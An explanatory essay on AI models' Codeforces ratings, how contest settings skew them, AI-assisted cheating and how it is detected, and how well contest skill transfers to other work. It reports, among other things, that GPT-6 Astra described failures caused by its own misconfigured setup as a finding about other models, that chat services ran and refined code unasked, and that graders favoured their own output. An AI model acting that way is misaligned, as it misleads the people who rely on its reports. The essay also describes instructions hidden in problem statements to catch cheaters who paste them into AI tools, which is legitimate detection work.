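The finals compared AI systems with small groups of people over a day or two. Developers also report Codeforces ratings for their models, which invite comparison with everyone who competes on the site. Developers or outside researchers estimated most of these ratings, using different methods.

### Three ways to rate a model

One method rates a model using only the difficulty ratings of the problems and its record of solving or failing them, so speed doesn't affect the rating. *LiveCodeBench Pro* treats each model as a contestant and finds the rating that best fits this record under the Codeforces formula. The calculation also includes a starting assumption about which ratings are plausible, so that even a perfect record gets a finite rating. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving*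 still used this method in November 2026.

A second method simulates entry to past contests. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 33 models on 387 problems from 54 Codeforces contests held between May and November 2024. A bot sent the models' programs to the site's own judge, so they were run against the same hidden tests and time limits as people's programs. About 30% of the problems have more than one correct output and need a special checking program, which outsiders usually can't get but the site's judge already has.

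Each model had up to eight attempts per problem. Quan and colleagues scored every solution as if the model had submitted it in the first minute, but deducted the usual penalty for earlier failures. They then inserted the model's score into the real standings to find its place, m, and solved this equation for its rating, r:

m = sum over all human contestants i of 1 / (1 + 10^((r − r_i)/400))

Each term is the chance that a person rated r_i finishes ahead of the model. Suppose three people took part, rated 1500, 1900 and 2300. A model that would have come first gets a rating of about 2114, and one that would have come second gets about 1687. The model's final rating is its average over all the contests. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rating, 1578.

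*Solvita* (2026), which describes a system for solving contest problems, uses a similar calculation and states that the result is not an official account rating. An official rating requires the third method, entering live rounds with an account.

### Solving quickly and solving hard problems

A rating based on places rewards speed. Suppose the same three people enter a two-hour round with problems worth 500, 1000 and 1500 points, and each problem loses 0.4% of its initial value per minute. A model solves the problems after 10, 40 and 90 minutes and scores 480 + 840 + 960 = 2,280 points. The person rated 2300 scores 2,400 and the other two score less than 2,000, so the model comes second and its rating is 1687.

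If the model instead solves the two easier problems in the first minute but still needs 90 minutes for the third, it scores 498 + 996 + 960 = 2,454 points and comes first, so its rating rises to 2114. The hardest problem it can solve is the same as before, and *LiveCodeBench Pro*'s method would give it the same rating in both cases. With thousands of contestants, the 174 extra points would usually raise its contest rating by less.

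This matters for interpreting the rating of about 2,700 that OpenAI announced for o3 in December 2024. OpenAI had previously described its method only briefly. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that the company simulated Codeforces contests with ten submissions per problem, and that o1-ioi reached a rating of 1807, better than 93% of competitors.

raoxj (2024), in *Performance Ratings vs Ratings of Solvable Problems for the Recent GPT Models*, asked how hard the problems were that o3 would have to solve. For each of eight recent rounds, raoxj looked up the score of the contestant whose performance was closest to 2727. The next step was to count how many problems a model would need to reach that score if it solved them in order, in the first minute and without a failed attempt.

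In the three rounds open only to Division 1, solving problems rated up to 1600 or 1700 was nearly enough, but the model also needed a 69–83% chance of solving the next problem, rated between 2100 and 2400. With one failed attempt on every problem, the chance it needed on those same problems rose to 79–93%. In a later version of the post, raoxj estimated that a performance of 2727 could reflect the reasoning skill of a person rated about 2200 to 2300.

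OpenAI's later account of the test shows that, for each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem with the same number of failed attempts, rather than the score for a first-minute solution. This removed most of the advantage of speed, and o3's final rating was still 2724.

The model also solved problems much harder than raoxj's minimum. In ten of the twelve test contests, it solved eight of the ten problems rated 2700 to 2900, though only two of the 20 rated 3000 or more. A person rated 2724 has about a 39% chance of solving a problem rated 2800. But o3 failed on a problem rated 2000, for which only one of its 1,162 programs was correct. raoxj was right that a performance rating does not identify the hardest problems a model can solve, but guessed too low for o3.

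The rating also depends on more than the model, because OpenAI had o3 write 1,162 programs for each problem and used a ranking method to choose up to ten to submit. On the ten problems rated 2700 to 2900, a program picked at random was correct only 31% of the time on average.

### How much the settings matter

Ratings for the same model can differ by hundreds of points. DeepSeek-R1 had a reported rating of 2029 at its release and 1530 in a later report. *When Elo Lies* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) investigated three possible causes of such differences, using five models and eight contests, two from each division.

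The order in which a model's programs are submitted can change its rating. If a model writes several programs for a problem and only some are correct, submitting a correct one first avoids any penalty, while submitting all the wrong ones first incurs the maximum penalty. The order changed one model's rating in one contest by 394 points, but the average effect was much smaller. For DeepSeek v3.1, the average rose from 17 points to 70 as the number of programs per problem increased.

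The choice of contests mattered more. DeepSeek v3.1's rating averaged 2070 in Division 2 and 948 in Division 4. Kimi K2 averaged 2388.5 in Division 1, more than 300 points above MiniMax-M2, but both averaged exactly 1500.5 in the easier Division 4 rounds, probably because they finished in the same places.

Chance also had a large effect. MiniMax-M2 averaged 1832, 1503 and 1483 in three runs on the same problems. In one Division 1 contest, DeepSeek v3.1 solved one problem in one run and none in another, which changed its rating for that contest by 1,348 points. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports a similar range across contests. Its 14-billion-parameter model performed above 2600 in one round and below 1000 in another, where it solved no problems despite eight attempts at each.

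These are extreme cases, and eight contests are too few for a stable average. Quan and colleagues found that most models' ratings varied between contests with a standard deviation of 300 to 500 points, but averaging over 54 contests reduced the uncertainty to about 50 points. Zheng and colleagues also used tests generated by a language model, which may not have accepted and rejected the same programs as the official tests. Averaging over many contests does not correct for differences in the rules. Two developers can each test a model on 50 contests and still get very different ratings if one allows a single attempt and the other allows ten submissions chosen from a thousand programs.

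### Gemini's rating and GrandCode's live rounds

In February 2026 Google announced a Codeforces rating of 3455 for Gemini 3 Deep Think. Only a few people have ratings that high. Taken at face value, the rating implies a 93% chance of solving a problem rated 3000 and a 44% chance of solving one rated 3500.

The result comes from a single attempt at each of 222 past problems, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026). The problems came from all Codeforces contests between April and October 2025, and Google included only those rated above 1500 by clist.by, a separate site that tracks contests. Editorials for all the problems had probably been public for months when the result was announced. The evaluation note doesn't give the model's training cutoff, so readers can't tell whether the solutions could have been in its training data. It also doesn't explain how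 Google converted the results into a rating or whether speed counted.

A month later, a system called GrandCode entered three live Codeforces rounds. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *GrandCode* that it came first in all three. They built it on Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.5. One part of the system proposes a fact about the problem and checks it on small inputs against a slow but reliable program. Another writes solutions, and a third looks for inputs that make them fail. On hard problems, the system keeps training itself during the contest.

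The search for failing inputs seems to work well. In a test on 50 Codeforces problems, solutions that passed the team's basic tests also passed the official tests for 42. Better tests raised this to 48, and feedback from the judge raised it to all 50.

Li and colleagues give two scores for each live round:

| Round | Division | Score with immediate submission | Score from a single account | Time to finish all problems |
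|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1087 | 2 | 9,269 | 8,334 | 51 minutes |
| 1088 | 1 and 2 combined | 16,511 | 15,008 | 101 minutes |
| 1089 | 2 | 11,596 | 9,506 | 57 minutes |

For the first score, the team submitted each solution separately as soon as it was ready and added up the points. This total leaves out some penalties for failed attempts, which the team considers small because no problem took more than four attempts. For the second score, the team submitted the full set of solutions from one account, using a different account in each round. It waited to submit them until the human contestants had nearly finished, which lowered the score.

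GrandCode's results are better evidence than Gemini's that a system can solve new problems, because nobody had published solutions when the rounds began. But they cover only three rounds, and two were in Division 2, where the official contestants are rated below 2100. Stronger people can enter unofficially, and Li and colleagues report that GrandCode beat several of the site's top-rated contestants. But Division 2 problems are easier, so the remaining round, a combined one, is the most informative. Three wins also don't determine a rating. And because the entries were undisclosed, nobody outside the team could supervise them.

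The site also prohibits such entries. Li and colleagues acknowledge that Codeforces removes accounts it suspects of using AI and examines high-ranking ones closely. Codeforces does not seem to have responded publicly to GrandCode. Quan and colleagues, by contrast, said that nobody should use their method during a contest because of the site's prohibition.

### How hidden AI use lowers honest contestants' ratings

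A contestant's Codeforces rating rises or falls depending on whether they finish above or below an expected place. That place is calculated from the contestants' ratings, so it is wrong if some of the other contestants are much stronger than their ratings suggest.

Suppose an honest contestant rated 1900 competes against 100 people rated 1700 and 100 rated 2100. Each lower-rated person has a 0.24 chance of finishing ahead of the contestant, and each higher-rated person has a 0.76 chance, so the expected number who finish ahead is 100. If exactly 100 do, the contestant's rating should stay about the same.

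If 20 accounts rated 1300 also enter, their owners submit AI solutions, and all 20 finish ahead of the honest contestant, the actual number ahead rises to 120. The formula gives each of these accounts only a 3% chance of finishing ahead, so the expected number rises by just 0.6, to 100.6. A person rated about 1809 would be expected to have 120 contestants ahead of them, so the honest contestant loses rating points despite performing as well as before.

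The loss depends on the AI users having ratings that are too low. If the same 20 accounts were rated 2500, the expected number finishing ahead of the honest contestant would be 19.4, and the contestant would lose almost no rating points. Most of the damage therefore comes from new accounts and from people who use AI only occasionally. Banning an account helps less if its owner opens another one with a low rating.

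Hidden AI use also makes problems look easier than they are. If 59 people solve a problem in a contest with 100 people rated 1700 and 100 rated 2100, the problem's rating is 2100. If another 20 of them solve it with AI, the count rises to 79 and the rating falls to 2000.

One user in a discussion that chenhongrui started thinks this happened to a problem in a round the user had set. None of the user's strongest testers had solved it, and they thought it deserved a rating of at least 2600, but more than 400 contestants solved it and its rating was 2200. The user says ChatGPT could solve it in several attempts. The case is inconclusive, because another contestant replied that the problem was nowhere near 2600, since the first simple method that came to mind worked.

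The same user reports that their LeetCode rating fell from above 3000 in December 2024 to between 2500 and 2600, and blames AI users. Under the formula, AI users could cause such a drop, but so could other factors, such as less practice.

### The Codeforces rule and its enforcement

Codeforces restricted AI use in September 2024. According to The Decoder, the rule followed OpenAI's release of o1, which had done well in simulated contests. Mirzayanov wrote that contestants may not give an AI system all or part of a problem to get code or a description of the solution, or ask it to fix a program that the judge has rejected. They may use AI to translate statements, complete small pieces of syntax and write routine code such as input and output functions. The rule applies to official and unofficial entrants, but not to practice outside contests.

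Codeforces relied mainly on the method it already used to detect copying. If two contestants submit matching code that was not on the internet before the round, the site treats the match as evidence of cheating. This catches contestants who paste the same output from a model, but not those whose model writes a different program or who ask it only for the idea. When a user raised this problem, Mirzayanov replied that the site also can't tell whether a large team is behind an account. "We cannot enforce all the rules strictly," he wrote, adding that he relied on most participants to follow them.

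Organisers have since tried other methods. *The most annoying user of Codeforces in Tajikistan* (d1nOzavr1k, March 2026) describes rounds whose problem statements contained invisible instructions for any AI system to give its variables an unusual name. The organisers then blocked users whose code contained that name. A contestant who reads the model's program before submitting it could easily remove the name.

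Administrators also look for sudden changes in an account's history. To explain why Codeforces upheld one ban, the administrator Vladosiya cited long programs written in a few minutes, a change in coding style and a rapid rise to a rating of about 2500 over three rounds. Vladosiya added that the contestant seemed to have used other accounts, which is against the rules. Each of the first three signs could have an innocent explanation, but together they make a stronger case.

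Smaller amounts of help are much harder to detect. A user in a discussion that Um_nik started gives the example of a contestant who asks a model for a hint on the hardest problem within reach, then writes the code without help. The code matches the contestant's usual style, and solving a problem with an even chance of success does not look suspicious. Even ten such successes in a row would happen by luck about once in 1,024 cases, or to about 17 honest people in a round with 17,000 contestants. The user points out that chess sites can collect evidence faster because every game contains many moves.

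Contestants have tried to estimate how much cheating there was from how far they moved up the standings after Codeforces removed accounts. After the Good Bye 2025 round, ink65536 moved from 3141st to 3017th, so 124 accounts above that place had been removed. Another contestant moved from 604th to 568th, which means the removal of 36 accounts, or 6% of those at or above the original place. In a Division 2 round, chenhongrui counted seven identified AI users in the top ten.

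These are the contestants' own counts, not official figures. They leave out anyone who escaped detection, and they may include people removed for other kinds of cheating or by mistake. The users who posted them had also noticed a large effect, so the rounds they counted may not be typical.

Some cheating occurred in Division 1, the highest division. The contestant DNR reported that AI had solved seven problems in one Division 1 round, and estimated that someone who submitted its answers quickly would have finished in the top four. DNR concluded that moving up to Division 1 no longer protects people from AI users and that ratings "don't have much value any more".

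### What Global Round 29 showed about solve counts

Cheating can also affect honest contestants' decisions during a round. In Global Round 29, more people solved problem G, worth 4,500 points, than problem F, worth 3,000. Um_nik, who coordinated the round, says many honest contestants saw this and skipped F, and sometimes E, because they thought G must be easy. One contestant, SirOcylder, complained that G was ideal for language models because it needed a mathematical argument and only a few lines of code.

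Codeforces later removed many of the suspicious entries and corrected the ratings. This could restore points lost to the removed accounts, but not the time contestants had spent on problem G. Um_nik, who was not involved in the removals and was not speaking for the site, thought some of the methods were questionable and might have caught several innocent contestants.

Um_nik advises contestants to trust their own judgement more than the solve counts, because a high count may now mean only that a problem is easy for a model.

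### Bans, separate divisions and supervised contests

AtCoder has replaced its restrictions on AI in short heuristic contests with a near-total ban. Contestants could previously use AI for ideas and code, but not for automated cycles of testing and improvement. AtCoder's *Planned Changes to the Generative AI Rules for AHC* (2026) explains that this rule became hard to apply because some ordinary chat services had begun to run and improve programs even when users had not asked them to.

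The ban took effect on 29 August 2026. AtCoder's *Generative AI Rule Changes for Short AHCs* (2026) gives two main reasons. AI could now develop ideas and improve programs from the problem statement alone, so results depended less on the contestant's own thinking. Contestants who paid more for AI services could also use better models and make more attempts.

Contestants may still use AI to translate the statement or the contest's tools, with a prompt that AtCoder specifies. They may also use certain code-completion features that AtCoder prohibits in its algorithm contests. AtCoder allows these features in heuristic contests because the solutions need much more code, and because the features respond immediately, without spending time reasoning about the problem.

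For long heuristic contests, AtCoder plans a "Human Only" division and a "With AI" division, but by August 2026 it had not set a date. Separate divisions would let people who use AI compete openly, but AtCoder would still have to detect anyone who used it secretly in the human division. AtCoder is also considering an official AI service, the only one contestants could use, which would give them all the same model and the same fixed allowance. The ranking would then measure how well people work with AI.

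Supervision is a more direct way to keep AI out. The Repêchage was a take-home mathematics test that could lead to a place on Canada's olympiad team. Bradford reports that the organisers discontinued it because of concerns about cheating, after students needed a perfect score to advance for the first time in its history. Results in supervised tests have stayed more or less the same, according to Bradford.

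The IOI, the ICPC World Finals and the AtCoder finals can supervise contestants in person, but they have room for a few hundred people at most. A site with thousands of contestants in each weekly round can't easily do the same. Users have suggested phone checks, screen recordings and separate ratings for people who verify their identity. These would make it harder to replace a banned account or hide a second window, but a contestant could still consult a model on another device. Honest people would also lose some privacy. According to one user in ink65536's discussion, Mirzayanov has rejected even text-message verification for that reason.

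Setters could instead try to write problems that models can't solve. *LiveCodeBench Pro* suggested this as a possible reason why three models' ratings fell in 2025. But Um_nik says the Codeforces rules for setters and coordinators don't require this, and doubts that they ever will: "LLMs are forbidden by the rules, that's that." Some contestants replied that coordinators had rejected good problems because AI could solve them. Um_nik thought those reports were one or two years out of date, and another coordinator denied ever rejecting a problem for that reason.

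Testing whether a problem is resistant to models would be difficult. One user suggested giving each problem to a model several times and accepting the problem if every attempt failed. But if each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts will all fail about 37% of the time, and someone with a larger budget could still find a solution by running more. The best systems are also stronger than the models most setters could test. After OpenAI's perfect score in AtCoder's 2026 algorithm final, a setter who rejected every problem such a system could solve might have very few left for people.

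## What a contest result shows about ability elsewhere

Understanding AI called AtCoder's 2026 finals probably the last time that people had a realistic chance of winning a programming contest against the top models. The same article added that human programmers were not obsolete yet. Both statements can be true, because getting from a contest score to a claim about ability elsewhere takes three premises:

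- The score came from solving the problems, not from recalling solutions.
- A model and a person with the same score have the same ability.
- That ability carries over to other work.

Much of GPT-4's success on old Codeforces problems depended on familiarity, so it was poor evidence of skill. Familiarity is much less of a concern for the systems that entered the 2025 and 2026 finals because their problems were new, although tools such as CPRet show that a new problem can repeat an old one. The larger doubts about those systems are how to compare them with people and whether their contest ability carries over to other work.

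### Why the inference worked better for people

Contestants learn and compete under similar limits. They have a few years to practise, they get tired, and they can write only a handful of programs in a round. Two contestants rated 2400 may know different techniques, but it is reasonable to treat them as roughly equal because both have had to read statements carefully, find methods and fix their own mistakes in the same amount of time.

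Nobody has time to practice every type of contest problem, so people who reach the top probably learn quickly and reason well, which helps in other work. Even so, a contest result would be an imperfect guide to ability elsewhere. If contest skill and skill at a programming job had a correlation of 0.5, contestants three standard deviations above average in contests would be, on average, 1.5 above average at the job. Most top contestants would be good programmers, but few would stand out at work as much as they do in contests.

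That correlation would describe people, and there is no reason to expect the same one for models, because a developer can give a model far more contest practice than a person could ever get. In Nvidia's olympiad study, the smaller model learned from 1.2 million worked solutions, which would take a person more than 300 years to study at ten a day.

Contestants with equal scores can also have different abilities. OpenAI's o3, rated 2724, did well on problems near that rating but failed one rated 2000, which a person rated 2724 would solve about 98% of the time.

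A contest score can also underestimate a model. GPT-4o had a beginner's rating of 592 on LiveCodeBench Pro, but it could translate a contract or explain a medical term, which its rating gave no reason to expect. Whether a model's contest skill carries over to other work therefore needs to be measured on that work.

### Open problems in algorithms

The best evidence that contest ability carries over to other work comes from research on algorithms in October and November 2026. One result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. Given a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so trying them all takes about 10^15 steps for 50 variables.

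The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, held that 3-SAT always needs exponential time. More exactly, there is some number c above 0 such that every algorithm takes at least 2^(cn) steps. Researchers used this assumption to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm either. OpenAI refuted it on 26 October. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

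2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

multiplied by a polynomial in the size of the formula. The hypothesis fails because the exponent, divided by n, eventually drops below any fixed c. It drops very slowly. With logarithms to base 2 and ignoring the constant factor, the ratio is about 0.66 when n is 2^100 and 0.13 when n is 2^10,000.

Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a day later. The paper states that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and that researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. Both companies' results come with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

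Unlike in a contest, no setter had written a solution to this problem, so the models could not have recalled one, and nobody could tell them that one existed. A contest judge could not have verified the result either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store an input large enough to show the algorithm's advantage, so only the proof can establish it.

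The second result concerns linear programming, which means choosing quantities to get the best total within a set of limits. For example, a bakery with 100 kg of flour and 40 hours of oven time might want to know how many loaves and cakes to bake for the highest profit. Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that an efficient method has existed since Leonid Khachiyan's work on the ellipsoid method, but the number of arithmetic steps grows with the number of digits in the data. Replacing 100 kg with 100.2573 kg can make the calculation longer, even though the bakery has the same number of products and limits.

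A strongly polynomial algorithm avoids this. Its number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of quantities and limits, and grows no faster than a polynomial in those two numbers. OpenAI released such an algorithm on 24 November. Huiberts describes the question as one of the two big open problems in optimisation.

OpenAI settled the other one on the same day by disproving the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another. On an ordinary cube, three are always enough. The conjecture held that the number needed is always bounded by a polynomial in the number of dimensions and faces.

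In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls leading two open online collaborations, one on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and one in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a question about families of sets. Neither group succeeded, and OpenAI later released solutions to both problems on the same day. People had therefore put much more effort into these problems than the few hours that contestants spend on the hardest problem in a final.

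The results are strong evidence that AI systems can do original work on algorithms, but weaker evidence that a contest score predicts this ability. The companies used internal models whose contest scores are not public, so readers cannot check whether models with higher contest scores do better research. The companies also chose which results to release, and readers cannot calculate a success rate from a list of solved problems without knowing how many others the models tried and failed to solve.

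Research of this kind also resembles contest work. The question is exact, the answer depends on a few ideas, and a computer can check the proof. The result does not have to be useful in practice. Szeider's calculation shows this for 3-SAT, and Huiberts makes a similar point about the Hirsch result. The smallest solid in OpenAI's construction has about 10^(10^19) dimensions, and the linear programming software that companies use does not follow edges from corner to corner as the conjecture assumes.

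### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, maintained by the non-profit Center for AI Safety, tests work that is much further from a contest. AI agents attempt real freelance projects that clients paid people to do. Reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's without knowing which is which, and the index counts how often the AI's is at least as good. The projects include 3D design, architecture, graphic design and video animation, according to DoNews' *Claude Fable 5远程劳动自动化率达16.1%创纪录* (2026), an automatically generated news brief.

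When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. DoNews gives a score of 16.1% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting. A reader of Epoch AI's newsletter mentions that the index has 240 projects. If it still does, Fable 5.2 succeeded on about 99 and failed on about 141.

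GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score on the Vals AI olympiad leaderboard, and a person who could do the same would be among the best young programmers in the world. But in Anthropic's table, the model succeeded on only about 21% of the freelance projects, so it would be wrong to conclude from its olympiad score that it could replace a typical freelancer.

But this is a harsh test of whether contest skill carries over to other work, because many of the tasks are visual. Few champion programmers could design jewellery or animate a video to a professional standard either. The index is good evidence against the claim that a model that wins contests can do most computer-based jobs, but it is much weaker evidence about programming jobs.

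### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, including data analysis, graphic design and planning research projects. Graders mark each result against a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

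In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. In November, Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many benchmarks.

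A model can meet 82% of requirements on average and still finish almost no tasks. If a task has 20 requirements and the model has an 82% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all 20 only about 2% of the time. At 95% per requirement, that rises to 36%, and at 99%, to 82%. Real requirements are not independent, but the example shows why a model can improve a lot without becoming able to work alone, and then become useful quite suddenly.

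Contest programs also have to pass every test, but a contest system can check its own program on small inputs and try again after a rejection. On Epoch's tasks, a model has to detect problems without that feedback. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as an important finding about the models, when a careful researcher would have suspected the setup.

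Epoch's test has its own bias, because the organisation removes tasks that AI can do. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing an acceptable chart on most first attempts, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that loses its easiest tasks will keep making models look unready, even as they take over more of the work. The finding that no model met the standard therefore applies only to the remaining tasks, not to everything Epoch's staff do.

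Even within computing, the ranking of models depends on the kind of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The gap is small, but an employer who used the mathematics scores to choose a model for maintaining a large program would choose the wrong one, and might make the same mistake using contest scores.

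### Is the gap growing?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. They are mainly concerned with forecasts that AI will soon automate AI research. Most tests of AI's ability to do this research use tasks with easily checked answers, on which models have improved rapidly, so the tests could make full automation look closer than it is.

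They have started to run open-ended tests of their own. In the first, AI agents wrote research papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected them. That word suggests the papers were not close to acceptance, which is more informative than the rejection itself, because leading AI conferences also reject most papers by people. The Epoch results are consistent with this, since models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement, even though the same organisation set and graded both.

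The new results on algorithms are consistent with Kapoor and colleagues' argument, because a computer can check a proof. If anything, they show how far models have come on work that can be checked this way.

AI systems are also improving quickly at open-ended work. On the Remote Labor Index, which depends on human judgement, the top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. That is a 27-fold increase in the odds of success, which would correspond to about 575 points on the Codeforces scale. On LiveCodeBench Pro, ratings rose by about 770 points from o4-mini-high in 2025 to Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026. The two scales are not really comparable, since a rating point may mean something different for a freelance project. But the figures do not show open-ended work failing to improve while contest skill rises quickly.

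Ceiling effects make the question harder to settle. Once contest scores reach their maximum, any progress on freelance projects narrows the percentage-point gap between the two. Kapoor and colleagues could answer that progress on checkable tasks has moved to open mathematical problems, which have no such ceiling. However, nobody has a common scale for comparing progress on those problems with progress on freelance work.

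Developers may also find ways to train models on open-ended tasks. Epoch's lists of requirements break a vague task into many smaller judgements, and a developer could reward a model for meeting each requirement. But it is hard to find a grader that is cheap enough to use millions of times. Models could do the grading, but in Epoch's November test they ranked their own output above better work by people. Training a model to score well with such a grader could make its work worse.

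There is clearly a gap between contest scores and performance on less defined work. The evidence that it is growing is much weaker.

### What a contest result should report

Readers can judge a contest result only if they know how the developer obtained it.

A developer should say when it stopped changing the system and when each problem became public. Both dates are easy to give when the system enters a live contest. For older problems, the developer should state the model's training cutoff and report separate scores for problems published before and after it. Google did not state the cutoff when it announced Gemini 3 Deep Think's rating.

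A recent date doesn't show that a problem is unfamiliar, because an old method can reappear under a new story. After a contest, the developer or organiser should search for the closest older problems and publish the matches. If a system solves ten of twelve problems, and four of those ten have near-copies in an archive, readers will want to know that it solved six of the other eight. The search will miss some matches, so a developer should also search its own training data, which outsiders cannot do.

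The report should state how many programs the system wrote, how many it submitted, how much computation it used, and its score for a single attempt. A price helps readers compare the effort with a person's. Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens to find its 3-SAT algorithm, which would cost $560 at Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million. The Nvidia procedure for the 2026 olympiad allowed roughly 150 million tokens per problem, which would cost $6,000 at the same price. These figures are only illustrations, because the systems were different models with different running costs. The smaller figure may also leave out earlier runs that failed.

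Internet access matters because one web search can make a hard problem familiar. Developers should also list the system's other tools, especially any that let it run its own code.

Finally, readers need to know who ran the test and whether anyone helped the system. Organisers or independent testers should supervise the entry. The developer should also announce it beforehand, because otherwise a company could enter many systems and publicise only the best. If ten systems each had a 20% chance of reaching the gold-medal standard, at least one would do so 89% of the time.

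Mathematics offers a partial model for such disclosure. Anthropic's 3-SAT paper briefly states how the result came about, including the date, the number of tokens and the division of work between Claude and the researchers. The website that hosts it labels the text as mainly AI-generated and reports that people understand "some parts" of it. By contrast, Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*, notes that OpenAI did not disclose the computing time, the instructions to the model or the amount of human guidance. These omissions do not weaken the theorem, because a proof is valid regardless of how someone found it, but they would do much more harm to a contest score, which is useful only for what it shows about the solver.

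Suppose a developer stops changing a system on 1 May and enters it in a supervised contest on 3 May, without internet access. The system solves nine of the twelve problems when it can choose from 1,000 programs for each, and five when it is limited to a single attempt. A search finds older copies of two of the problems, both of which the system solved. Readers can work out that it solved seven of the ten problems with no known copy, and that extra attempts accounted for four of the nine successes. Ten problems is a small sample, though, and seven successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

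### Where contest problems are still useful

Contest problems can still rank smaller and cheaper models, as the wide spread of scores below the leaders on the Vals AI leaderboard shows. Such a ranking is directly relevant to someone who needs a small model to write short, efficient programs. The problems should be newer than every compared model's training cutoff, or the ranking may reflect familiarity with them.

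They can also help separate stronger models if the test allows only one attempt per problem or sets a fixed computation budget. Suppose one model solves each problem 90% of the time with a single attempt and another does so 60% of the time. On ten problems, they should score about nine and six. With ten attempts per problem and a perfect way to check answers, both would almost always score ten, so their scores would rarely differ.

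Researchers can also use contest problems to compare training methods. Nvidia's researchers measured the same model before and after each stage of training, which only required the problems and scoring to stay the same. They did not need to assume that the model's score meant the same as a person's, or that its skill carried over to other work.

Supervised contests also remain a good way to compare people, because contestants attempt the same problems in the same hall without outside help. An AI system's perfect score does not change how those contestants rank against each other.
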